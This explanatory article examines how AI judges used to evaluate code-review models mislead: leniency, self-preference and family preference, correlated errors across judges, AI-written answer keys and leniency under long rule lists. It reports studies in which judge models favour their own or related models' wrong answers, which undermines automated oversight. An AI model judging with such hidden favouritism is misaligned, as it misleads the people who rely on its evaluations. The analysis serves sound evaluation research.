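With 1,000 independent comments per version, the 95% interval around the 10-point gain runs from about 6.9 to 13.1 points. With 100,000, it runs from about 9.7 to 10.3. The interval covers the uncertainty from grading a sample of the comments each version might write. In the bottom row of the table above, version B is 10 points worse, but a larger sample still narrows the interval around a reported gain of 10.

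Schultzberg describes a case where judging errors hide an improvement. The judge accepts 90% of valid outputs and 5% of invalid ones, far better than any result on CRJudgeBench. The new version raises true quality from 63% to 65%, but the judge accepts only 87% of its valid outputs, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The measured change is −0.25 points. In a similar case with a true gain of 1.6 points and 1,000 tasks per version, he calculates that the measured change would be a loss 58% of the time. With 100,000 tasks, the same calculation gives about 99%. The larger test is more likely to mislead the team because it reduces the random error that sometimes hid the bias.

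Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, observed the problem in the scores of individual systems. They repeated an evaluation 50 times, each time computing a 95% confidence interval from raw judge scores. None of the intervals contained the reference value.

Comparisons with human votes give similar results. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges regrade 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. In 23 pairs of chatbots, one had a win rate of at least 60% among voters. With 25 verdicts per pair, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reliably picked the voters' favourite in 22 of those pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to do so in 8 pairs and GPT-6 Luna in 16, at every sample size tested up to 100 verdicts. Far more verdicts might resolve some of these failures, since the judge's win rate could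 be close to even. In other pairs, the judge consistently preferred the chatbot that voters liked less.

### Whether judge bias cancels in a comparison

Many teams accept that their judge is lenient but argue that this doesn't matter, because the same judge grades every version and the bias cancels when they subtract one score from the other. *CR-Bench-v2* relies on a milder form of this argument when it advises comparing systems using scores from the same judge.

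If *s* and *f* are constant, subtracting one score, *R* = *f* + *p*(*s* − *f*), from another cancels the first *f* and leaves the true gain multiplied by *s* − *f*. The reported gain then has the right direction if *s* is greater than *f*, but the wrong size. If the rates are not constant, the reported gain also includes *p*₂(*s*₂ − *s*₁) + (1 − *p*₂)(*f*₂ − *f*₁). The rates can change even when the judge stays the same, because they depend on the outputs being judged.

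*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the condition. With unlimited data, one judge's scores are enough to rank systems correctly if there are only two possible grades, the judge has the same error rates for every system, and it does better than random. With three or more grades, equal error rates are not enough, and even the full distribution of the judge's scores can be compatible with opposite rankings.

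An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a comment deserves 1 if it is false, 2 if it is true but trivial and 3 if it is true and useful. The judge grades false and useful comments perfectly but gives 90% of trivial comments a 3. Reviewer model A writes 20% false, 60% trivial and 20% useful comments, while model B writes 35%, 20% and 45%. Model B has the higher true average, 2.10 to 2.00, but the judge gives it the lower one, 2.28 to 2.54. The judge makes the same mistakes with both models, but a much larger share of model A's comments are trivial ones that it overrates. The same problem can occur with ratings from 1 to 10.

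The error rates are unlikely to be exactly equal in practice. A small difference may be harmless if the judge is fairly accurate, but it matters much more if the judge is lenient, because leniency shrinks the effect of a real improvement without shrinking the effect of uneven errors. In the example of a true rise from 50% to 60%, the improvement adds only 2 points to the score. That gain would disappear if *f* were 5 points lower for the new version, and double if *f* were 5 points higher.

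Evidence on how much judging error differs between systems is mixed. Landesberg and Narayan used one chatbot to learn how to predict a stronger grader's scores from a cheap judge's scores, then tested the method on four others. It worked for a near-copy, a premium version and one with a different prompt, which supports the idea that bias often cancels between related systems. For a chatbot designed to be unhelpful, it overestimated the stronger grader's scores by an average of 0.31. Because the stronger grader was GPT-5, the test could not detect errors that GPT-5 shared with the cheap judge.

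Vossler and colleagues recalculated rankings on five benchmarks while letting error rates differ more and more between systems. On three benchmarks the rankings hardly changed, with correlations above 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems. The systems on Omni-MATH had similar scores, so a modest difference in error could reorder them. Successive versions of one reviewer model are likely to have similar scores too.

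Han and Kim measured the differences directly against human votes. The table shows how many points higher or lower each judge scored a company's chatbots than the voters did. The columns run roughly from the chatbots that voters ranked highest to those they ranked lowest.

| Judge | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −3.2 | −6.6 | −10.4 |
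| Claude Opus 5.5 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −19.0 | −15.9 | +10.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −11.4 | −7.4 | −14.5 | −12.5 | +24.5 |

The differences for Haiku may be mostly harmless. They follow the voters' ranking, and a judge with the voters' tastes but less random variation would exaggerate the gaps in this way. That can't explain the figures for Opus 5.5, which raised the lowest-ranked chatbots and lowered those in the middle. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, and Opus 5.5 ranked it fourth. Luna's very large shift in favour of Anthropic's chatbots may be partly because it ran with reasoning turned off.

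These figures don't give *s* or *f*, because a vote records which answer a user preferred, not which was correct. Opus might have been right in cases where presentation swayed the voters. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared AI judges with human panels on marketing ideas and also found that judges favoured particular models. Changing the judge often reordered the results. However, this study also used human taste as its reference.

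The two versions in the running example are probably more alike than chatbots from rival companies. If version B differs from version A only by a line in its prompt, it is reasonable to guess that the judge's error rates are similar on both. But if the team replaced the underlying model, the style of the comments and the kinds of mistakes in them may have changed, so the judge's error rates on version A are weak evidence of its error rates on version B.

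## Why AI judges favour their own and related models' work

If the team's judge runs on the same model as version B, self-preference may lead it to accept version B's comments more readily than version A's. Family preference is the same tendency towards other models from the judge's family. Either one makes the judge's error rates differ between versions, which can create a false gain. A judge can also accept a related model's mistakes without favouring that model, because it would have made the same mistakes itself, and most remedies for favouritism do little about this.

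### When choosing one's own output is a bias

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's in 100 pairs and picks its own 80 times. If its answers are better in 80 of the pairs, it may be a good judge. If they are better in only 50, at least 30 of its choices were wrong. The count is 80 in both cases, so a test for self-preference needs a separate measure of answer quality.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, to measure how often a judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse. In one test, each of eleven judges did so between 40% and 68% of the time, averaged across seven opposing models.

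In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues use a third party's labels to adjust for answer quality, and still report that judges favour their own model families. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues object that this method does not distinguish cases where the favoured answer is better from cases where it is worse, so the practical harm remains unclear.

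### Recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines whether judges favour their own outputs because they recognise them. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles. Each model then saw pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person. It had to pick the better summary in one test and its own in another. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

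The researchers had no human ratings for these pairs, but the models' disagreements gave indirect evidence. If two models judged the same pairs by the same standard, the probabilities they gave to their own summaries would add up to 1. The sums were above 1, so quality alone could not explain the choices. Each model might still have favoured features that its own writing happens to have, without recognising that writing as its own.

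To test the role of recognition more directly, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples, which raised their accuracy at recognising their own summaries above 90%. Self-preference rose with recognition. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between the two, which suggests that the pattern was not a side effect of one kind of training. The researchers accept that a correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. Before training, GPT-3.5 also reversed its choice in 58% of pairs when the two summaries swapped places, and Llama 2 did so in 89%, so much of their apparent preference was for a position.

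Another explanation is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and perplexity measures how badly those probabilities predict a given text. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, since it consists of words to which the model assigned high probability. If judges rate predictable text more highly, they will favour their own writing, even when they don't recognise it, and that of any model that writes similarly. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) cites Wataoka and colleagues (2024) for this explanation and tests it across model families.

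### Votes for wrong answers

A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. If a model misunderstood a programming task when it wrote the code, the same misunderstanding can make a correct solution look wrong. In January 2026, Roytburg and colleagues published a way to separate this from self-preference. They took questions that the judge had answered worse than a reference model and recorded the probability that it voted for its own answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured the probability again. They count only the amount by which the first probability exceeds the second as self-preference.

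The table shows the average probabilities that four judges would vote for the wrong solution on a set of programming tasks, where running the code shows which solution is right. The middle column can be calculated from the other two.

| Judge | Its own wrong code | Other models' wrong code | Excess for its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1% | 50.5% | −0.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.8% | 31.3% | +6.5 points |
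| Gemma-2-27B | 41.0% | 32.6% | +8.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 points |

The samples are small, at 45 to 107 wrong solutions per judge. Across all nine datasets, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. Among the clear cases that remained, Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. But on the kind of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models'. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so that reversal depends on another AI judge.

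The 10.4% figure describes the cause of the errors, which are as frequent as before. Llama-3.1-70B still gave 38% of its votes to its own wrong code. But the cause matters a great deal when comparing two versions. The judge extends most of that leniency to any model that fails the task, which tends to shrink the reported difference between versions. The remaining 6.5 percentage points favour only the judge's own side and can create a difference where none exists.

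The baseline also has a weakness, because two answers can be wrong for different reasons and the judge presumably finds its own error convincing. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge's. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, control for quality by having GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every response out of 10 and treating two responses as equally good if their average scores differ by at most 0.25. A judge shows self-preference if it picks its own response from such pairs more often than predicted by a baseline that excludes its own responses. Among 20 models, the more capable ones were not reliably less biased. Asking judges to compare responses on one quality at a time, instead of overall, cut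 the bias by 31.5% on average.

But GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same response, more than twice the largest gap at which two responses count as equal. Averaging their scores reduces random disagreement but doesn't remove any preference they share. Yang and colleagues checked the method against three human experts, who agreed with it on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs. That makes the "equal quality" label plausible but too imprecise to settle a small difference.

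### Blind grading and authorship labels

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison by having models choose story elements from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 elements, and the same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria. The choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

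Seven of the ten judges gave higher average scores to their own selections when authorship was hidden. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. This fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores. The average effect was also not significant in a second analysis that kept all ten judges and allowed the effect to differ between them.

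The estimated spread between judges in that analysis was also large, at about 0.4 to 0.6 points. An average near zero can therefore combine judges that favour their own selections with judges that mark them down. A team that uses one judge needs to know which kind it has, and can't tell from the average.

The second experiment used selections that a judge had scored almost equally without knowing who had made them. The judge then saw each one labelled "your own selection" or "another language model", and half the labels were false. Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, while the true author made no measurable difference. Most judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another's, but Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label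 raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores.

These tasks have no right answers, so the effect on verdicts about code could be smaller. The blind result is also weak evidence against familiarity as an explanation. Chae and colleagues argue that each judge should have found its own choices the most familiar, yet did not favour them. But everyone chose sentences from the same list, so one author's wording could hardly be more predictable than another's. In code review, reviewer models write their own comments, so one model's wording can again be more predictable to a judge than another's.

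### Judges and candidates from the same family

In September 2026, Awuni and colleagues tested model-written text with a crossed design, in which every judge grades every candidate. Four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. Judges graded outputs from related models but never their own.

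The design shows why the obvious comparison is misleading. The table gives each family's average share of support, where 50% means it won as often as it lost.

| Family | From its own family's judge | That judge's average for other families | Other judges' average for this family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
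| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Comparing the first and last columns of percentages keeps the candidate the same and changes only the judge. All four families received more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing the first two columns makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi neutral, but that difference may reflect answer quality, since Qwen's answers were the strongest in the test and Yi's the weakest. In an extra check on pairs where two human graders agreed, adjusting for the human verdict did not weaken the effect.

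Differences in the judges' consistency could produce part of this pattern without any favouritism. Qwen's judge changed its choice least often when the answers were swapped, and a more consistent judge would give any strong model family a higher score. But this can't explain Gemma's result, because Gemma's judge reversed 79% of its choices. Those reversals counted as ties, which pulled the judge's scores towards 50%, yet it still scored Gemma above 50% while the other judges scored Gemma below.

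The results also support familiarity as part of the explanation. Over the first 400 characters, same-family answers had a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is to a model) of about 2 for the judge, compared with about 4 for other answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. They do not attribute that 61% to familiarity, because some other property could make an answer more predictable and also lead the judge to favour it. The models are also old by current standards, and the prompts did not test code.

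Training a model on a judge's answers can create a similar relationship between the two, even if they come from different companies. In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues found the resulting bias especially hard to detect on subjective questions and criteria. A judge deciding whether a review comment is helpful may therefore be more exposed to this bias than one deciding whether a line of code can fail. A list of developers would not reveal the connection, so a team has to find out which model wrote the reviewer model's training examples.

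### Shared errors without favouritism

Suppose a software library used to return an empty value when a file was missing but now raises an error. Models from two companies learned from years of text about the old behaviour. A reviewer model comments that the code should check for the empty value, and the judge accepts the comment. The judge would have accepted the same false comment from a rival model or a person.

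*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same errors on multiple-choice questions. Across pairs drawn from 71 models, when both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%, though even unrelated models would probably agree more often than that because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Still, agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

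They then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This judge marked an answer right if it matched its own, regardless of which model wrote it. It still overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it shared some of their mistakes. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. The same effect can hide a real gain if version B is a better reviewer than the judge.

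Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern when judges graded written answers without an answer key. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scored its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. The link between similar mistakes and higher scores is a correlation, as Goel and colleagues could not change a model's mistakes while keeping its ability the same.

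They also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of different developers' models became more alike as accuracy rose. If the team replaces version A's old model with a stronger one, it could therefore unintentionally make version A's errors more like the judge's. There may be fewer errors, but the judge may accept a larger share of them.

### Two judges with the same error rate

A second judge is useful to the extent that it errs on different comments from the first. Suppose two judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of 1,000 comments. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the comments. If their errors have a correlation of *φ* (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), the share that both get wrong is 0.04 + 0.16*φ*.

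| Correlation of errors | Both right | Judges disagree | Both wrong | Error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 320 | 40 | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 720 | 160 | 120 | 14.3% |
| 1 | 800 | 0 | 200 | 20% |

As the judges' errors become more alike, the judges agree more often, but their agreement becomes less informative. A team might save money by having people check only the disagreements. If the judges' errors were independent, reviewers would check 320 comments and leave 40 wrong verdicts in place, whereas with a correlation of 0.5 they would check 160 and leave 120. The team would see only the lower rate of disagreement and could mistake it for better accuracy.

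### What the remedies remove

Using a judge from another family removes direct self-preference and the extra support for related models, which was 3 to 8 points in the test by Awuni and colleagues. But it removes much less of the error that judges share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine judges from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each question. The correlation between judges' errors was about 0.44 within the same family and averaged 0.39 across different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between two judges from different families, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

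A panel combines several judges' votes, so if only one of nine judges favours version B, the other eight can usually outvote it. Kohli cites earlier work in which panels beat single judges, but points out that it compared them with the average judge. In his tests, the panel was 72.0% accurate on one dataset, against 71.8% for its best member, and did worse than its best member on the other three. Identifying the best member requires human labels, so a panel may still be a sensible choice for a team that has none.

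Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is now the average correlation. For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. People also disagree about many of the questions, and Kohli did not test code review, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

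Majority voting has a more basic problem in code review. It amplifies whatever most judges tend to do, and in Pan and colleagues' test all five judges accepted most of the invalid comments. GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-5.5 caught 27, 25, 15, 16 and 12 of the 130, for a total of 95 catches. A majority vote needs three judges to catch the same comment, so it could reject at most 31, however the catches overlap. If the catches were independent, it would reject only about 3.

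Rejecting a comment if any judge objects would catch at least 27 invalid comments, and about 71 if the judges' catches were independent. It would also wrongly reject up to 24 of the 229 valid comments. The rule catches more when the judges miss different invalid comments, but even 71 is little more than half of the invalid total.

The choice of panel members can also affect which candidate wins. Awuni and colleagues found that the winner changed in 18.5% of comparisons when they went from a balanced panel to one in which a judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. A panel with two judges from version B's family and one from version A's would be a poor choice for the team.

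Deleting model names, signatures and phrases such as "your earlier comment" from the judge's prompt takes little effort and removes the effect of labels. However, the judge may still recognise the wording or find it familiar. Chae and colleagues had a separate model rewrite the research proposals in a uniform style before grading. Rewriting is riskier for review comments, because changing one word can make a true comment false. Hiding authorship also doesn't help when the judge shares the author's error, because the judge finds the false claim convincing whoever makes it.

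Having every judge score every generator's work provides the most information, because it reveals family preference that a single judge's scores conceal. Suppose the judge from version B's family reports the original gain of 10 points, and a judge from version A's family accepts 82% of A's comments and 86% of B's, for a gain of 4. This shows that the size of the gain depends on the judge. It doesn't establish that either judge favours its own family, because a judge that is worse at separating valid from invalid comments also reports a smaller gain. Adding generators and judges from other families would show whether judges repeatedly favour related models.

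Even a large grid can only detect differences between judges. If every judge accepts the outdated claim about the missing file, the grid shows complete agreement and no family preference. All the judges would then give a higher score to a version that makes the claim more often.

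## AI-written answer keys and grading rules

If a model wrote the answer key, its mistakes affect every score, even when the judge comes from an unrelated company, because the judge grades against that key.

Suppose a model writes an answer key listing 100 code defects, of which 80 are real and 20 are its own misreadings of the code. Version A of a reviewer model finds 50 of the real defects and repeats none of the key's mistakes. Version B, which runs on the model that wrote the key, finds 45 of the real defects and repeats 12 of the mistakes. A judge that has no connection to either version and matches comments to the key perfectly gives version A 50% and version B 57%, although version B found fewer real defects. The evaluation is circular because version B runs on the same model that wrote the key.

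### How CR-Bench-v2 builds a test case

The cases in *CR-Bench-v2* begin with real bugs. One comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django lets programmers index a group of database columns to speed up searches, and also require the values in those columns to be unique. If the same columns had both, deleting the index could crash the program, because the lookup for the index returned both the index and the uniqueness rule when only one result was allowed. The fix made the lookup ignore unique indexes. The table traces this bug through the benchmark.

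| Step | Who or what did it | Result for the Django bug |
|---|---|---|
| Report and fix the bug | People working on Django | A small fix to one file |
| Decide whether code review might have caught it | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kept |
| Find the pull request behind the faulty lines | Git and GitHub records | Pull request 8432 |
| Describe the defect | Claude Opus 4.5 | A short account of the crash and its cause |
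| Label its type, impact and severity | Claude Opus 4.5 | Three labels |
| Review the pull request | GPT-5.2 | A comment about support for old versions of Python |
| Compare the comment with the description | An AI judge, with a human check on a sample | "Noise", in the human check |

The benchmark also uses Claude's description as the reference comment, where another might use a second model-written text. One "Bug Hit" on the pull request is enough to count the defect as found.

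The defect's existence doesn't depend on a model's opinion, because someone reported it and someone changed the code to fix it. This is a substantial advantage over a key that a model writes by reading code and listing what looks wrong. The search for the pull request also uses records from outside the models, but it can still pick the wrong one, because Git shows which change last touched a line, and that change may not have introduced the fault. GPT-5.2's comment on the Django case mentions newer Python syntax "used throughout this PR", which suggests a clean-up across many files. If the clean-up only updated the syntax around an older bug, the benchmark tests reviewers on a defect that the pull request did not create.

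Claude's filter and the search for a single pull request together cut the full collection from 2,294 cases to 584, and the human-validated part from 500 to 174. According to the paper, the filter keeps defects that a reviewer could infer from the code change. Under the published prompt, Claude instead judges whether the fix corrects an error that an earlier change introduced and that a more careful review might have prevented. Claude makes this judgment from the bug report and the fix. The pull request is identified only in the next step, so Claude hasn't seen what reviewers would have read.

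A case that no reviewer could solve lowers every system's score, so it does little harm to a comparison. A filter that favours the kinds of bugs Claude finds obvious could do more harm, because it might help reviewer models that resemble Claude. The researchers acknowledge that the filter may exclude defects a human reviewer could catch.

Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is related to the model that wrote the descriptions, it may favour comments with similar phrasing when it acts as judge. This does not appear to have made it generous overall, since it reported the lowest share of known defects found for eight of the nine systems. None of the four reviewer models the researchers chose is a Claude model, but a Claude-based reviewer added later would share a family with both this judge and the model that wrote the key.

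With GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek V4 Flash as judge, the judge and the answer key no longer come from the same model family. This does not protect against a wrong description, because all three judges read the same one. The human experts labelled 60 review comments, which tests the matching, but they did not audit the 174 descriptions. A programmer could compare each description with its fix. Each description is under 100 words, so this would take far less work than labelling every comment from nine systems.

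### Judges with right and wrong reference answers

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much a reference answer affects a judge. They began with 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot test that came with reference answers written by GPT-4. Fifteen of the 40 references were wrong or inconsistent. One of the wrong ones gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. GPT-4 lost a minus sign, got 0, and explained that the three points lie on a line.

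The researchers corrected these references by hand and added 160 new business and finance questions with answers written by experts. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts with finance degrees graded each of the 1,200 responses. After dropping the responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict, Krumdick and colleagues used five of the models as judges. In one test, a judge was given a right and a wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the right one, with either no reference, a reference it had written itself, or one written by a person.

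The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge and the analysts, separately for questions the judge had answered correctly and incorrectly.

| Judge | Answered correctly: none / own / human reference | Answered wrongly: none / own / human reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.30 / 0.16 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 / 0.88 / 0.91 | −0.08 / −0.08 / 0.75 |
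| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.21 / 0.14 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.02 / 0.56 |

Writing its own reference helped every judge on questions it could already answer. It helped none of them on the questions they got wrong, where four of the five agreed with the analysts slightly less than they had with no reference, although most of these drops are within the margin of error. Human references made a very large difference on those questions. With human references, the small Qwen model reached an agreement of 0.63 on the questions it had got wrong, while GPT-4o, using references it had written itself, reached only 0.16 on the questions it had got wrong.

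An average over all questions can hide this. A judge that answers 90% of a test correctly will agree well with people overall, but the remaining 10% are probably the questions that separate the best systems. These models are old by current standards, and a newer judge would get fewer questions wrong, but it would still need help with the ones it missed.

Human-written references seem to help because they are correct. When Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges GPT-4o answers that people had verified as correct, the advantage of human-written references shrank. For most of the judges, these references came from another model, so a team can let a model draft its answer key if people verify it. However, the researchers caution that a model's own references increase its self-preference, and verification may not remove that effect.

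Judges often rejected correct responses because they differed from a wrong reference, but a reference for an unrelated question did not have this effect. Occasionally a judge noticed that the reference was wrong and graded the response correctly. A wrong entry in a code-review key would similarly penalise a reviewer model that had read the code correctly.

In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, the judge writes an ideal review comment before grading the real one. If the results on finance questions carry over to code review, the ideal comment will improve the grading when the judge understands the code change and may worsen it when the judge doesn't. The judge's scores don't show which case applies.

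### Lists of required facts

An answer key can be a list of required facts instead of a complete model answer. Researchers who evaluate search and question-answering systems have long used such lists, and they call the facts nuggets. For a report on a meteorite, the list might include where the meteorite fell and the age of its oldest material. The report's score is the share of the listed facts it contains.

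In this method, people decide which facts matter, and a model checks whether each one appears in the text. A model asked simply to rate the report would have to do both. In code review, experts could list the defects that any good review of a pull request must mention. *CR-Bench-v2* works much like this with one required fact per case, except that a model writes the wording of that fact.

Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, recommends this division of labour in *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* She considers models very reliable at matching, which people find tedious, but expects their suggestions about what is essential to be biased and partly invented. In her view, the method protects against circularity only if models don't write the lists. She also warns against having people approve model-written lists without checking them carefully, and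 suggests that people write the first entries and let a model generalise from them.

In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Walden and colleagues (2026), including Dietz, tested whether a model can write the lists after all. In their pipeline, Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarises each source document and writes one to six questions with answers found in it. Other models merge equivalent questions and discard implausible answers. A small classifier then scores the remaining questions on 19 criteria, such as clarity and relevance, and the pipeline keeps the best 20 for each topic. The classifier learned to recognise good questions from human-written examples, so some human judgment about importance remains in the system.

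The main test covered 59 report-writing systems on 16 topics from a 2025 shared task. Li and colleagues ranked the systems using different lists and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the share of system pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A tau of 0.734 means that about 87% of pairs are in the same order.

| List of facts, with a model doing the matching | Tau with the ranking from human-written lists and the same matching | Tau with the ranking from fully human grading |
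|---|---|---|
| Written by people | (the standard) | 0.578 |
| *DoGMaTiQ* with Claude | 0.734 | 0.505 |
| *DoGMaTiQ* with Llama | 0.319 | 0.505 |
| Random choice from Claude's questions | 0.591 | 0.372 |

The first row casts some doubt on Dietz's confidence in matching. Both rankings used lists written by people and differed only in whether a person or a model did the matching, yet they agreed on only about 79% of pairs. Many of the systems may have been so close that small errors reordered them, and human matching isn't perfect either. Replacing the human-written lists with Claude's lowered agreement modestly further, to about 75%. Agreement fell much more when Claude's questions were chosen at random, so the selection step that learned from human examples is important.

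Ten of the 59 systems used Crucible, a report generator that runs on Llama, writes its own list of likely facts and composes a report to cover them. These ten systems stood out with greatly inflated scores when Llama also wrote the lists for the evaluation, but not when Claude wrote them.

Li and colleagues credit both the change of model family and the use of source documents. But the Llama version also drew its questions from source documents, and that didn't prevent the inflation. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence for the change of family than for the documents. Li and colleagues expect Crucible would gain a similar advantage from Claude's lists if it ran on Claude. An automatic list can resist circularity only while the systems under evaluation use unrelated models, which the organisers of a public benchmark can't control.

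The effect on the rankings is less clear than the inflation. Llama's lists agreed poorly with the human-written ones, plausibly because of circularity. But Llama's lists agreed with fully human grading as well as Claude's did on the ordinary tau. Claude's scored higher only on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking (0.383 to 0.287).

People and models can also choose different facts even when their rankings agree well. On the topic of the Murchison meteorite, Li and colleagues paired each of ten human questions with the closest automatic one and found only two clear matches. In one pair, the person asked what the sugars in the meteorite indicate about the origin of life, while the automatic question was about the method scientists had used to find them. Scores on single topics varied widely, and the rankings agreed because such differences averaged out over 16 topics.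 A team can't rely on this averaging to find out whether its reviewer model catches the one defect that would lose customer data.

The paper's conclusion is close to Dietz's view, since it presents automatic lists as a complement to expert work, not a replacement. A reasonable compromise is to use the lists to compare many unrelated systems cheaply, and to have people write or verify them when a decision depends on the result. A different problem arises when developers learn what is on the list and tune a system to cover it.

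### Leniency in long sets of rules

Many judges grade from a list of rules instead of an answer key. Even when people write the rules carefully, a judge may apply each one less strictly as the list grows. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior. Six judges read 500 exchanges between users and AI models. Each judge checked every rule in a separate request, then all 57 in one.

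In a December 2026 summary, Liao and colleagues describe a user who asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. An AI model replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this reply broke a rule on regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violations when it was given the same rule along with the others.

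Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change of this kind, nearly always towards leniency. Some of the largest changes were in rules about style, such as being concise or warm, but important safety rules were affected too. The longer list had changed how the judges read the individual rules. When they had to give a verdict on each rule before the overall verdict, the two almost always agreed, so they were not simply adding up their findings wrongly.

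Liao and colleagues also measured how often the overall verdict conflicted with the separate ones. Conflicts rose from roughly 10–30% of exchanges with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Part of that rise would occur even if leniency on each rule stayed the same. For example, a judge that sees one rule at a time and raises false alarms independently on 2% of them would raise at least one on 68% of exchanges with 57 rules. The rule-by-rule comparison is therefore better evidence of leniency than the growth in conflicts.

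The study has no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so it can't establish which verdict was right. A judge given only the rule "be creative" may be too strict because no other goals are mentioned. But a scoring method is hard to defend if the meaning of one rule depends on how many other rules are listed with it.

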